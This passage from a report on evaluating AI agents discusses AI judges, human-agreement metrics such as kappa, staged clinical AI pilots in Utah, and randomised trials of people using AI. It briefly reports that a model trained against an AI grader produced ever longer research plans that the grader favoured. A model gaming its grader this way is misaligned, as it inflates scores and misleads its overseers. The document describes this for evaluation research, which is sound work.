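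| Criterion | Between AI judges | Between AI judges and people | Between people | AI–human agreement as a share of human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language quality | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Invented content | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |

On the two subjective criteria, the AI judges agreed with one another about as much as people did with each other, but they agreed much less with people. Their shared standard of quality therefore differed from the human one. Most of the gap in agreement between judges and people disappeared on the third criterion, where a judge could verify the answer, and the best single judge did as well as a held-out person.

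Using a panel of AI judges doesn't solve the problem. If five models all overrate long, polite refusals, their average will too. Mukherjee and colleagues found that combining judges moved the scores towards what the judges had in common, not towards human scores. Adapting the judges with examples and further training helped only a little. On a separate set of health questions, it raised the average correlation with human scores from 0.08 to between 0.12 and 0.18, depending on the method.

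The five models include some old ones, such as GPT-4, and newer judges may well do better, especially in English. But agreement between judges would be poor evidence that they do. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for harmful social behaviour such as flattery, using a Claude model as the judge. Replacing the judge with a GPT or Gemini model hardly changed the ranking (rank correlation of at least 0.96). This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on which of the three judges is used, but it doesn't show that people would rank the models the same way. Huang and colleagues also checked their judge against human verdicts.

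### Validating a judge for one agent

Granqvist and colleagues' work at AstraZeneca is a useful example for a small organisation. They wrote 100 test questions and had five experts grade the answers to a sample of 30, weighted towards complicated questions. The experts and the AI judges got the same definitions of each criterion. Four models then graded the same answers three times each, and the researchers took each model's majority grade.

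Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the experts overall. Showing it examples of their grading raised its alignment with the majority vote of the five experts from 0.80 to 0.86. Because this alignment is with a majority vote, it doesn't show that the model grades as well as one expert.

The overall figure also combines criteria on which the experts agreed to very different degrees. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.63 on whether an answer was complete, but only 0.12 to 0.27 on relevance, clarity and scope. Where the experts hardly agree, matching their majority is weak evidence of a good judge. A retailer should therefore validate its judge separately on each criterion, using cases that it hasn't shown the judge as examples. It should also count the cases the judge doesn't grade, because leaving them out could change the score. Claude Opus 4.7's content filter,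 for example, blocked two of the 30 chemistry questions.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

An imperfect judge can still be useful if the evaluator measures its errors. Suppose the judge passes 70% of 1,000 refund decisions. Supervisors then check a random 100 of them and pass 60, while the judge passed 72 of the same 100. The corrected estimate is

judge's rate on all cases + (people's rate on checked cases − judge's rate on checked cases)

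= 70% + (60% − 72%) = 58%

The judge was 12 points too generous on the checked cases, so the correction takes 12 points off its overall rate.

How precise the result is depends on how often the judge and the supervisors disagree. Suppose the 100 checked cases divide like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors pass | 58 | 2 |
| Supervisors fail | 14 | 26 |

The supervisors and the judge disagree on 16 cases. The 58% estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. The supervisors' 100 verdicts alone would give 60%, with a margin of about 10 points. The judge's 1,000 verdicts have added only about as much precision as 50 more human verdicts would.

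If the judge and the supervisors had instead disagreed on 40 cases, 26 one way and 14 the other, the correction would still be 12 points, but the margin would grow to about 12. The retailer would then do better using the supervisors' verdicts alone. The size of the correction doesn't show whether a judge is worth using, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

### When the correction fails

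The correction works only if the checked cases are a random sample of the cases being scored. If supervisors check only refusals that customers have appealed, they will see a larger share of bad refusals than there is among all refusals. The evaluator can check a larger share of the difficult cases, as long as each one gets less weight in the average.

The correction also fails when the judge's errors change. Suppose the retailer switches to an agent that writes longer, more polite messages, and the judge now passes 80% of its decisions. The old correction would give an estimate of 68%. If supervisors checked a new sample of 100 decisions and passed 55, while the judge passed 82 of the same 100, the new estimate would be 53%.

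Training an agent against an AI judge makes such a change likely. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans, using a copy of the original model to grade them against a checklist. In early runs the plans grew much longer. Longer plans are more likely to cover each item, and AI judges tend to favour length. The researchers set a strict length limit, then had machine-learning experts spend 225 hours comparing plans. The experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals. This comparison was needed to show that the improvement wasn't limited to the AI grader's scores.

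The same problem affects comparisons between agents. Subtracting 12 points from both agents' scores doesn't change the gap between them, so if the judge favours one agent's style, that bias remains. Each agent therefore needs its own human-checked sample.

A sample of 100 can also miss rare errors. If the judge overlooks a serious violation in 1% of cases, the sample has a 37% chance of containing none of those cases. The correction adjusts only the average. It doesn't identify which of the judge's 700 passes were wrong, so the retailer can't use it to decide which customers to pay.

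Finally, the corrected score is only as reliable as the human verdicts behind it. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had already merged. If the retailer's supervisors are as strict, 58% may be close to the best score any agent could get from them. The retailer can check this by having the supervisors grade some of their colleagues' decisions without knowing who made them.

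## Measuring how closely decisions match human judgement

Once people have judged a set of requests, the evaluator has two lists of decisions, theirs and the agent's, and needs a measure of how well they match. The obvious choice is the share of requests on which the two agree, but this can make a poor agent look good. Suppose the refund agent and an expert supervisor each decide the same 100 requests:

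| | Expert approves | Expert refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent approves | 85 | 5 |
| Agent refuses | 5 | 5 |

The agent and the expert agreed on 90 of the 100 requests. However, the agent refused only five of the ten that the expert refused, and an agent that approved everything would also have agreed with the expert 90% of the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two deciders would reach by chance, given how often each of them approves:

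κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here both approve 90% of requests, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the agent that approves everything.

If the agent and the expert each approved half of the requests, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the agent. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* compared chatbots with the majority view of a group of experts on 40 questions. ChatGPT matched the majority on 82.5% of questions, with a kappa of 0.757, and Claude on 67.5%, with a kappa of 0.562. Both kappas are higher than the refund agent's 0.44 despite lower raw agreement, because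 the advice could fall into several categories, so chance would have produced only 26% to 28% agreement. A retailer should compare the agent's kappa with the kappa between two supervisors on the same requests, since a published figure from another test is a poor benchmark.

Kappa also treats all disagreements alike. In the orthodontic study, reviewers saw a safety concern in 49 of the 68 answers that differed from the experts' majority view, and none in the other 19. The retailer can weight disagreements by their cost, as it does errors.

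Even so, kappa can reveal differences that a general quality rating misses. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* compared the model's advice on gynaecological cancers with the decisions of a tumour board, a group of specialists who plan treatment together. The two got superficially similar quality scores, but kappa was only 0.258 to 0.334. The model's inconsistency probably explains part of the low agreement, as its answers were fully consistent across same-day repeats in only 37.2% of cases.

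### Do the agent and the staff fail on the same requests?

Where a right answer exists, the evaluator can also ask whether two deciders make their mistakes on the same cases. This is error consistency, and it has the same form as kappa:

error consistency = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Here c is the share of cases that both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If their accuracies are a and b, then e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

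Suppose the agent and a supervisor are each right on 90 of 100 requests, so e is 0.82.

| Mistakes in common | Both right or both wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 of 10 | 82% | 0 |
| 8 of 10 | 96% | 0.78 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, but with eight shared mistakes, the agent and the supervisor mostly get the same requests wrong. That is some evidence that they decide in a similar way, though both may be following the same badly written policy. It also makes the supervisor a poor check on the agent. If the supervisor judges requests the same way when reviewing the agent's decisions as when deciding alone, the supervisor would miss eight of the agent's ten mistakes, compared with one if the mistakes were unrelated. High error consistency may suit a retailer that wants an agent to stand in for its staff, but low consistency is better for a second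 opinion.

### When the experts split 60/40

Kappa assumes a single human answer for each request. Now suppose that 60% of experts would approve a certain disputed claim and 40% would refuse it. An agent that always approves such claims agrees with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time. An agent that reproduces the split, approving on 60% of its runs, agrees with a random expert only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

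of the time. Scoring by average agreement therefore rewards the agent that always sides with the majority, even though the other one gives a more faithful picture of what the experts think.

An evaluator can reward an agent for matching the experts' split by comparing distributions. One simple measure adds up the absolute differences between the agent's share and the experts' share for each option, then halves the total. The majority agent's distance from the experts is (|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) / 2 = 0.4, and the other agent's is 0.

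The better measure depends on the agent's job. An agent that simulates customers or predicts how staff would vote should reproduce the split. An agent that decides real claims probably shouldn't, because two customers with identical claims would get different answers 48% of the time. The retailer could instead have that agent follow the majority, or escalate claims where it predicts staff would disagree.

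The evaluator also has to compare the distributions of decisions on each request, because an agent could approve 60% of all claims, the same share as the experts, and still approve the wrong ones. Measuring how experts split on a request takes many experts. If six out of ten approve, the share among all similar experts could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

A cruder way to allow for disagreement is to give credit for more than one option. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared several models with a panel of breast cancer experts. First-choice agreement was 54% to 64%, and rose to 77% to 89% when the top two options counted. The second range excludes questions with only two options, where every answer would have passed. With three options, a random guess would still pass two times in three, so much of the rise may come from the easier standard.

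### The script concordance test

Medical schools have a more careful method of giving partial credit. In a script concordance test, the examinee reads a short case with a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learns one new fact and says how it changes the picture, on a scale from −2 to +2. Experienced doctors have already answered the same questions separately. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, give the usual scoring rule:

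credit = panel members who chose this answer / panel members who chose the most common answer

The retailer could write such questions for its agent. Suppose the agent is inclined to approve a damage claim and then learns that the customer made two similar claims this year. Of 15 supervisors, nine say approval becomes somewhat less appropriate (−1), four say nothing changes (0) and two say approval becomes much less appropriate (−2).

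| Answer | Votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9 | 9/9 = 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| −2 | 2 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that overreacts to the earlier claims gets 0.22, while one that thinks they count in the customer's favour gets nothing.

The human level on such a test is below 100%. On this question, the supervisors would average (9 × 1 + 4 × 0.44 + 2 × 0.22) / 15, or about 0.75. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports similar results in practice, with averages of 76.7 for specialists, 71.2 for residents (doctors training in the specialty) and 51.6 for medical students. Only somebody who picked the panel's most popular answer every time would score 100, so this test also favours the majority view, although a reasonable minority view loses fewer marks.

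Fournier and colleagues recommend 15 panel members for important examinations and warn that scores are less reliable with fewer than ten. They also report that questions on which the panel partly disagrees detect differences in clinical experience better than questions on which everyone agrees. This conflicts with the usual advice for agent benchmarks, to keep only tasks that two experts would mark the same way. An evaluator who follows that advice may discard the questions that best separate good judgement from book knowledge. But questions with very wide disagreement mostly add noise. Fournier and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers still debate how best to score the test.

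### Language models take the test

A 2025 study in *NEJM AI* by McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these questions, from ten international collections, to ten language models. According to PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the human comparison came from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 fully qualified (attending) physicians. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, ahead of GPT-4o at 63.9%. The models matched or beat the students on several examinations but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

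Training to reason at length gave no clear advantage. GPT-4o, which lacks that training, scored higher than o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro (52.1%). An early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, had already noted that o1-preview trailed GPT-4o on this test, in contrast to their results on other medical benchmarks.

The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the ranking. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) report in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and "no change" too rarely. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, which draws on an interview with McCoy, reports that 30% of the questions contained a red herring, a new fact that shouldn't alter the diagnosis. According to the article, the models treated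 it as significant about 90% of the time. The refund agent might make the same mistake by refusing a refund because of an irrelevant detail, such as the customer having moved house.

A later experiment, *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), found no such fault. Adding neutral evidence at 4,545 points in patients' histories did not change the risk that models predicted, and redundant evidence left the prediction unchanged 97% of the time. The models did respond more to strong evidence that a patient was getting worse than to strong evidence of improvement. Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant facts, but the tasks also differ. Red herrings are meant to tempt people, and asking how a new fact changes the diagnosis hints that it does.

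The models McCoy and colleagues tested are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, though the overconfidence may have persisted. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study of 21 models on 29 standard cases. The models did best at final diagnosis and management, and worst at the early stages, because they settled on one explanation while several were still possible.

ER-Reason builds on this method, using real notes from an emergency department. Jiang and colleagues report that it has 787 script concordance-style questions across 194 cases, which test whether a model revises its judgement in the right direction and by the right amount as evidence arrives. It has 2,555 physician annotations, or about three per question. With three votes, one physician changing their vote can turn the most popular answer into the minority one, so scores on single questions must be rough.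 ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* also lists a script concordance test as a planned part of its suite.

### Rating several ways to drive

Driving has the same problem, because a car often has several sensible options. Developers commonly test a driving model by measuring the average distance between its proposed path and a human driver's recorded path. This measure works tolerably on ordinary roads, but in rare situations it can rank a dangerous path above a safe one.

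Suppose a cyclist has fallen in the road, and the recorded driver steered around her. A model that stops and waits is safe, but it will soon be 20 metres from where the recorded driver was. A model that passes one metre too close to her will hit her, even though it stays very close to the recorded path.

In 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo released a dataset of rare driving situations and a measure called the rater feedback score. Human raters score several possible paths for each situation from 0 to 10. A model whose path stays close to a rated path gets that path's score, and loses points as its path moves further away. A model that stops for a cyclist can therefore score as well as one that steers safely around her.

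This measure still uses distance, but now to match the model's path with one that people have rated. A good path that nobody rated will score badly. Refund requests have fewer possible outcomes, so the retailer can mostly avoid this problem by having supervisors rate every realistic decision on a disputed claim. A full refund might get 9, a replacement 8 and a refusal 3.

### Matching one particular person

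In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tries to match an AI system to one person instead of a group. Its first subject was battlefield triage, deciding which casualties to treat first when there isn't enough time or equipment for everyone. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) explains that the programme seeks an alignment score, a number for how closely an algorithm's decision-making resembles that of the person relying on it. The hope is that this score will show when it is appropriate to trust the algorithm, meaning to be willing to delegate a difficult decision to it.

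An early version of the method appears in the Medical Triage Alignment dataset, which Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, built from 62 written scenarios. Each scenario tests one of six attributes that influence how people decide:

| Attribute | A person high in it tends to | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rule even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
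| Fairness | Treat people alike whatever their group or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefer the option with the more predictable result | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stay with the current patient | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients who behaved well | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Try to save the most people | 21 |

Every answer has a label for a high or low value of the attribute being tested. The tester gives the model a target, such as high moral desert, and the model scores 1 if it picks an answer with the matching label and 0 otherwise. Alignment accuracy is the average of the six attributes' mean scores. All six attributes count equally, so a scenario has more weight if its attribute has fewer scenarios, and one protocol scenario counts seven times as much as one utilitarian scenario.

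Hu and colleagues steered a model by putting a definition of the attribute and the desired level into its instructions. In a stronger version, they prompted the model five times with the target level and five times with the opposite level, then counted votes from the first five for an answer and votes from the other five against it. In an example from *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. Without steering, the model chooses to treat the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. When steered towards high moral desert, it chooses the other person and cites that person's greater moral merit.

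The next table averages Hu and colleagues' results for high and low targets.

| Model | No steering | Instructions | Instructions and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50% | 78% | 85% |

An unsteered model scores 50% by construction, because an answer that matches the high target fails the low one. Any score well above 50% is therefore an effect of the steering, and this effect was large for every model except Falcon. These models are small and old, so current ones can probably follow such instructions better.

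However, a high score on the dataset shows that the model understood the attribute and acted on it, not that it decides as any real person would. The people who wrote the scenarios also assigned the labels, which they designed to be obvious, and another researcher checked them.

Steering a model towards a real person's judgement can be much harder. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) compared three leading models of the time with one clinician, who had chosen which patient to see first in each of 200 pairs. Their agreement with the clinician, measured by kappa, was between 0.17 and 0.23, equivalent to roughly 60% agreement on an even two-way choice. Kohane then showed the models 100 of the clinician's other decisions as examples. Kappa rose from 0.17 to 0.26 for GPT-4o but fell from 0.23 to 0.14 for Gemini Advanced and from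 0.17 to 0.05 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Kohane also proposed an index of how well steering works, which adds the change in the model's agreement with the person to the change in agreement between the model's own runs. The retailer should consider the two changes separately, because a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. If steering lowers an agent's kappa with the supervisor by 0.1 but raises its consistency by 0.3, the index is +0.2 even though the agent now disagrees with the supervisor more often and more consistently.

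Descriptions of a person's background don't seem to help much either. Ravichandran and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B towards the answers that different social groups gave in opinion polls, but average accuracy only rose from 58.6% to 58.8%. For people on high incomes, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.4%. On the triage scenarios, the same model improved from 48.6% to 74.1%. This suggests that it works better to find out which considerations drive a person's decisions and steer by those, though the triage labels were probably also easier to match.

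Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), an account by one of the programme's contractors, describes a system that works this way. A language model scores each option on the relevant attributes, and a separate statistical step makes the recommendation. A simple version for refunds might score each decision from 0 to 1 on strictness about rules and on concern for the customer's loss, then choose the one nearest to the supervisor's own profile:

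| Decision | Strictness | Concern for customer | Distance from Ann (0.8, 0.3) | Distance from Ben (0.5, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Refund half | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Refund in full | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The agent refuses the claim if it is working for Ann and refunds half if it is working for Ben. Separating the scores from the choice lets a reviewer see why the decisions differ, and makes it clear that the customer's refund depends on which supervisor the retailer chose to copy.

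### Does a closer match produce more trust?

The programme later tested the idea on people who do this work. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical participants. Most were probably combat medics, since combat medics made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. The researchers used four attributes: how far a person favours patients who weren't to blame for the situation, favours members of their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of treating those already found.

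Each participant first made a series of triage decisions, which the researchers used to build a profile of that participant. The participant then saw decisions from three AI systems and rated their trust in each. One system was steered towards a similar profile, one was steered towards a very different profile, and one was an unsteered baseline. The alignment score measured how closely the AI's decisions matched the participant's own.

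People trusted better-aligned systems more. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 in the test with one attribute at a time (63 people, 189 ratings) and 0.23 in the test with several attributes (64 people, 256 ratings). Both were statistically significant, but alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust (0.22² ≈ 0.048). If the data are roughly normally distributed, the better-aligned system gets the higher of two randomly picked ratings about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlations were small even though the study included systems chosen to be badly aligned, which should make any link easier to see.

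When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline in the test with several attributes, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This can happen even when ratings correlate only weakly with alignment, because some people may rate everything high and others everything low. Suppose one medic rates the aligned system 4.2 and the baseline 4.0, while another rates them 2.2 and 2.0. Both prefer the aligned system, but the correlation between alignment and rating across the four ratings is only 0.10. A forced choice removes these personal differences, but it also counts a slight preference the same as a strong one.

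The 85% result therefore suggests that participants usually preferred the system more like themselves, but they might not hand over a real decision to either system, since the forced choice didn't let them reject both. Kitware also mentions a separate 85% figure, DARPA's target for the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, up from 60% in the first phase.

McVay and colleagues also found that the profiles predicted some of what people did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients. This matters because a profile that described only how people answer a questionnaire would be a poor model for a system to copy. Still, an alignment score only weakly predicts how much any one person will trust a system. It may be more useful for choosing between two systems that have already passed other tests.

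### Matching people is not the same as being right

The main objection to all these measures is that the people may be wrong. They have biases, disagree with one another, and sometimes make worse decisions than the agent would, so an agent that perfectly matches people also reproduces their mistakes.

Favouring one's own unit is a hard test case. Suppose two soldiers are wounded, and the one from another unit is in more danger. A medic with a strong attachment to his own unit treats his comrade first. An agent steered to match that medic does the same, gets a high alignment score and may well earn the medic's trust, but nobody asks the other soldier to rate his trust in it. In Hu and colleagues' earlier dataset, favouring one's own group counts as a lack of fairness. The First Geneva Convention also allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment.

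Measuring the attribute is still worthwhile, because an army would want to know if its medics differ in this way, but using the measurement as a target causes problems.

The retailer and the army can both deal with part of this by choosing whose judgement the agent should match, and on which questions. The army could let medics set how cautious an agent is but require strict impartiality between units, and have people from several units judge the results. The retailer could let Ann and Ben differ on half refunds but forbid the agent from favouring customers with expensive addresses, even if past decisions show that staff do. This works only for biases that somebody has noticed, and people will disagree about which attributes of users the agent may copy, but a written rule is easier to challenge than a habit that has to be inferred from old decisions.

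Comparing reasons as well as choices helps to find the biases. Two medics may treat the same soldier first, one because he is bleeding faster and the other because he is a friend. Asking the agent for its reasons isn't enough. Jiang and colleagues point out that a coherent explanation from a language model may not describe how it reached the answer. A better test is to swap the soldiers' units and keep their injuries the same. If the agent's choice changes more often than when the identical case is repeated, the unit is influencing the decision. The retailer can swap customers' addresses in the same way, and can also give the swapped requests to its staff.

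Where outcomes are known, evaluators should score decisions against them as well as against human judgement. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists studies in which AI systems did better than doctors. In one, OpenAI's o1 gave an exact or nearly exact diagnosis at the triage stage in 67.1% of 76 real emergency cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. In at least 11.8% of cases, then, o1 was right where the physicians were wrong, and a measure of agreement would count each of those diagnoses as an error. Agreement with doctors can therefore be the wrong target for a diagnosis, although most of the listed studies used simulated or tidied-up cases and don't show that AI gives better care in a hospital.

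Evaluators can't check every decision against an outcome, though. Although a later test can confirm a diagnosis, no test can show how much weight a medic should give to rescuing a comrade. The retailer can score decisions about missing parcels against what the courier eventually finds. But no later finding will establish whether five weeks was "a reasonable time" to report a fault, so for that kind of question the agent's agreement with well-chosen supervisors is probably the best measure available.

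## Checking test results against real use

An agent that agrees with well-chosen supervisors on 100 collected requests may still do badly when live customers write to it. Tabassi and colleagues argue that contained tests can't replace trials in the setting where the agent will work, because its behaviour depends partly on its users and on the organisation around it. Organisations can move from testing to use in steps, giving the agent more freedom as the evidence accumulates.

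| Step | What the agent does | What it can detect that a benchmark can't | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Decides live requests, but only staff decisions take effect | Today's mix of requests, untidy records, slow or broken connections | How customers respond to the agent |
| Limited pilot | Decides for a small number of customers, under review | Customers' replies and the effects of real actions | Rare errors, and whether customers would have done as well without it |
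| Randomised trial | Handles a random share of the work | Whether results are better with the agent than without it | Changes after the trial ends |
| Sampled review and repeated tests | Works mostly alone | Gradual or sudden drift | Errors outside the sample |

### Running silently beside staff

In silent running, the refund agent receives every live request and records what it would do, while staff decide without seeing its answer. The agent can't harm a customer at this stage. The retailer would quickly notice that its new online form had changed the mix of requests. It would also find faults that might not appear in a test copy of its systems, such as a courier's database that takes a minute to respond.

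Silent running works less well for an agent that asks questions. If the agent would have asked for a photo of the damage, nobody knows what the customer would have sent unless the staff also asked for one.

High agreement at this stage can also mislead. A state official said in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) that Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, had data showing that its recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. But matching doctors is easy if they approve nearly every renewal request, so the disagreements are more informative. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that Doctronic rated the medical risk of cases where its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and that the ratings ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The retailer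 could sort its own disagreements by the money at stake.

### A staged release: acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The app chooses a treatment based on photos of the patient's face and a medical history. The pilot is limited to adults with mild to moderate acne and to eight medicines applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). These limits reduce the harm any single mistake can do.

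The release has three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and physicians review each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample, though reports differ on how often. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay describes a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

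Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreement, lists two conditions the company must meet to move to the next stage, besides reaching a required number of patients. The AI's prescriptions must agree with the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not miss a single "hard stop", a reason to send the patient straight to a physician. The company must also report any harm to a patient within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

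The first stage mainly tests whether physicians accept the AI's choices, not whether they would have made the same ones. In the second stage, physicians still check every case, but a mistake can reach the patient before they catch it, so the state starts to learn how the AI's uncorrected decisions affect patients.

Chance also affects which systems pass the 95% condition. Nolla says that before the launch, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. With one prescription per patient, a system whose true agreement rate is 96% would fall short of 95 out of 100 about one time in five. A system with a true rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time. So the condition is fairly good at stopping a poor system but will sometimes delay an adequate one.

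Such caution takes time, and after about three months Doctronic's earlier pilot was still in its first stage, in which a clinician authorised every renewal. The Utah office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measures of benefit for later stages.

### What 100 cases without a serious error can show

Suppose the acne AI gets through its first 100 patients without a serious error. If its true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

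p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 cases, p is about 3%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

| Cases without a serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Almost none |

The 3% is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. But the result doesn't rule out an error rate that would cause almost 300 serious errors among 10,000 patients. Nolla's medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. That is enough to find much rarer errors, if somebody checked each case for them.

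The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error and that later patients resemble the first 100. If reviewers catch only 60% of serious errors, the upper limit rises from 3% to about 5%. A bad reaction that appears three weeks after the prescription may not be in the review.

The condition about hard stops is weaker than it looks, because most patients have none. If five of the first 100 patients have a hard stop and the AI catches all five, it could still be missing as many as 45% of them. A benchmark is a better test because an evaluator can write 300 cases in which the patient is pregnant or has a weakened immune system, both of which rule out a prescription from the app. If the AI gets all 300 right, it could be missing at most about 1% of such cases.

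### People using a model can do worse than the model alone

A randomised trial shows whether customers would have done just as well without the agent, which a pilot doesn't. Chance decides who gets the agent, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. The trial also tests the agent and its users together.

Bean and colleagues ran a randomised experiment of this kind on medical advice with 1,298 participants in the UK, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that the researchers assigned each participant to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or a source of their own choice. Participants read medical scenarios, named possible conditions and decided what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care. The researchers also gave the ten scenarios directly to the models.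 The results below come from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

| | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | Under 35% | About 44% |

According to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs*, people who used a model chose the right action no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. A developer who tested only the models would have expected them to help a great deal with identifying conditions.

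The drop came from the conversations between participants and chatbots. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports that participants often left out relevant facts, and that some misunderstood or ignored the advice. The simulated patients in many tests don't behave like this. The refund agent would have the same problem if a customer forgot to mention that the parcel had arrived open, or read "we need a photo" as a refusal.

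The participants were acting out scenarios, so real patients might take more care or panic. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing facts. Still, subject expertise doesn't guarantee that a person will use a model well. *Exploring patient trust* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, in which access to a model didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

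### Do AI tools make experienced developers faster?

METR studied a similar question with programmers in a 2025 trial. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes the design. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature software projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI use. When AI was allowed, developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

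Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Both the developers and outside experts had substantially overestimated how much AI would help, so surveying them would have produced the wrong answer. A coding benchmark couldn't have measured the effect either, because it doesn't time people working with and without the tool.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (between 38% less time and 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (between 15% less and 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the trial understated the gain.

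The trial may have underestimated how much time AI saves, because developers had become reluctant to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them. The true time saving is 20%. If the developer withholds three of those four tasks, the trial measures a saving of only 7%.

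METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

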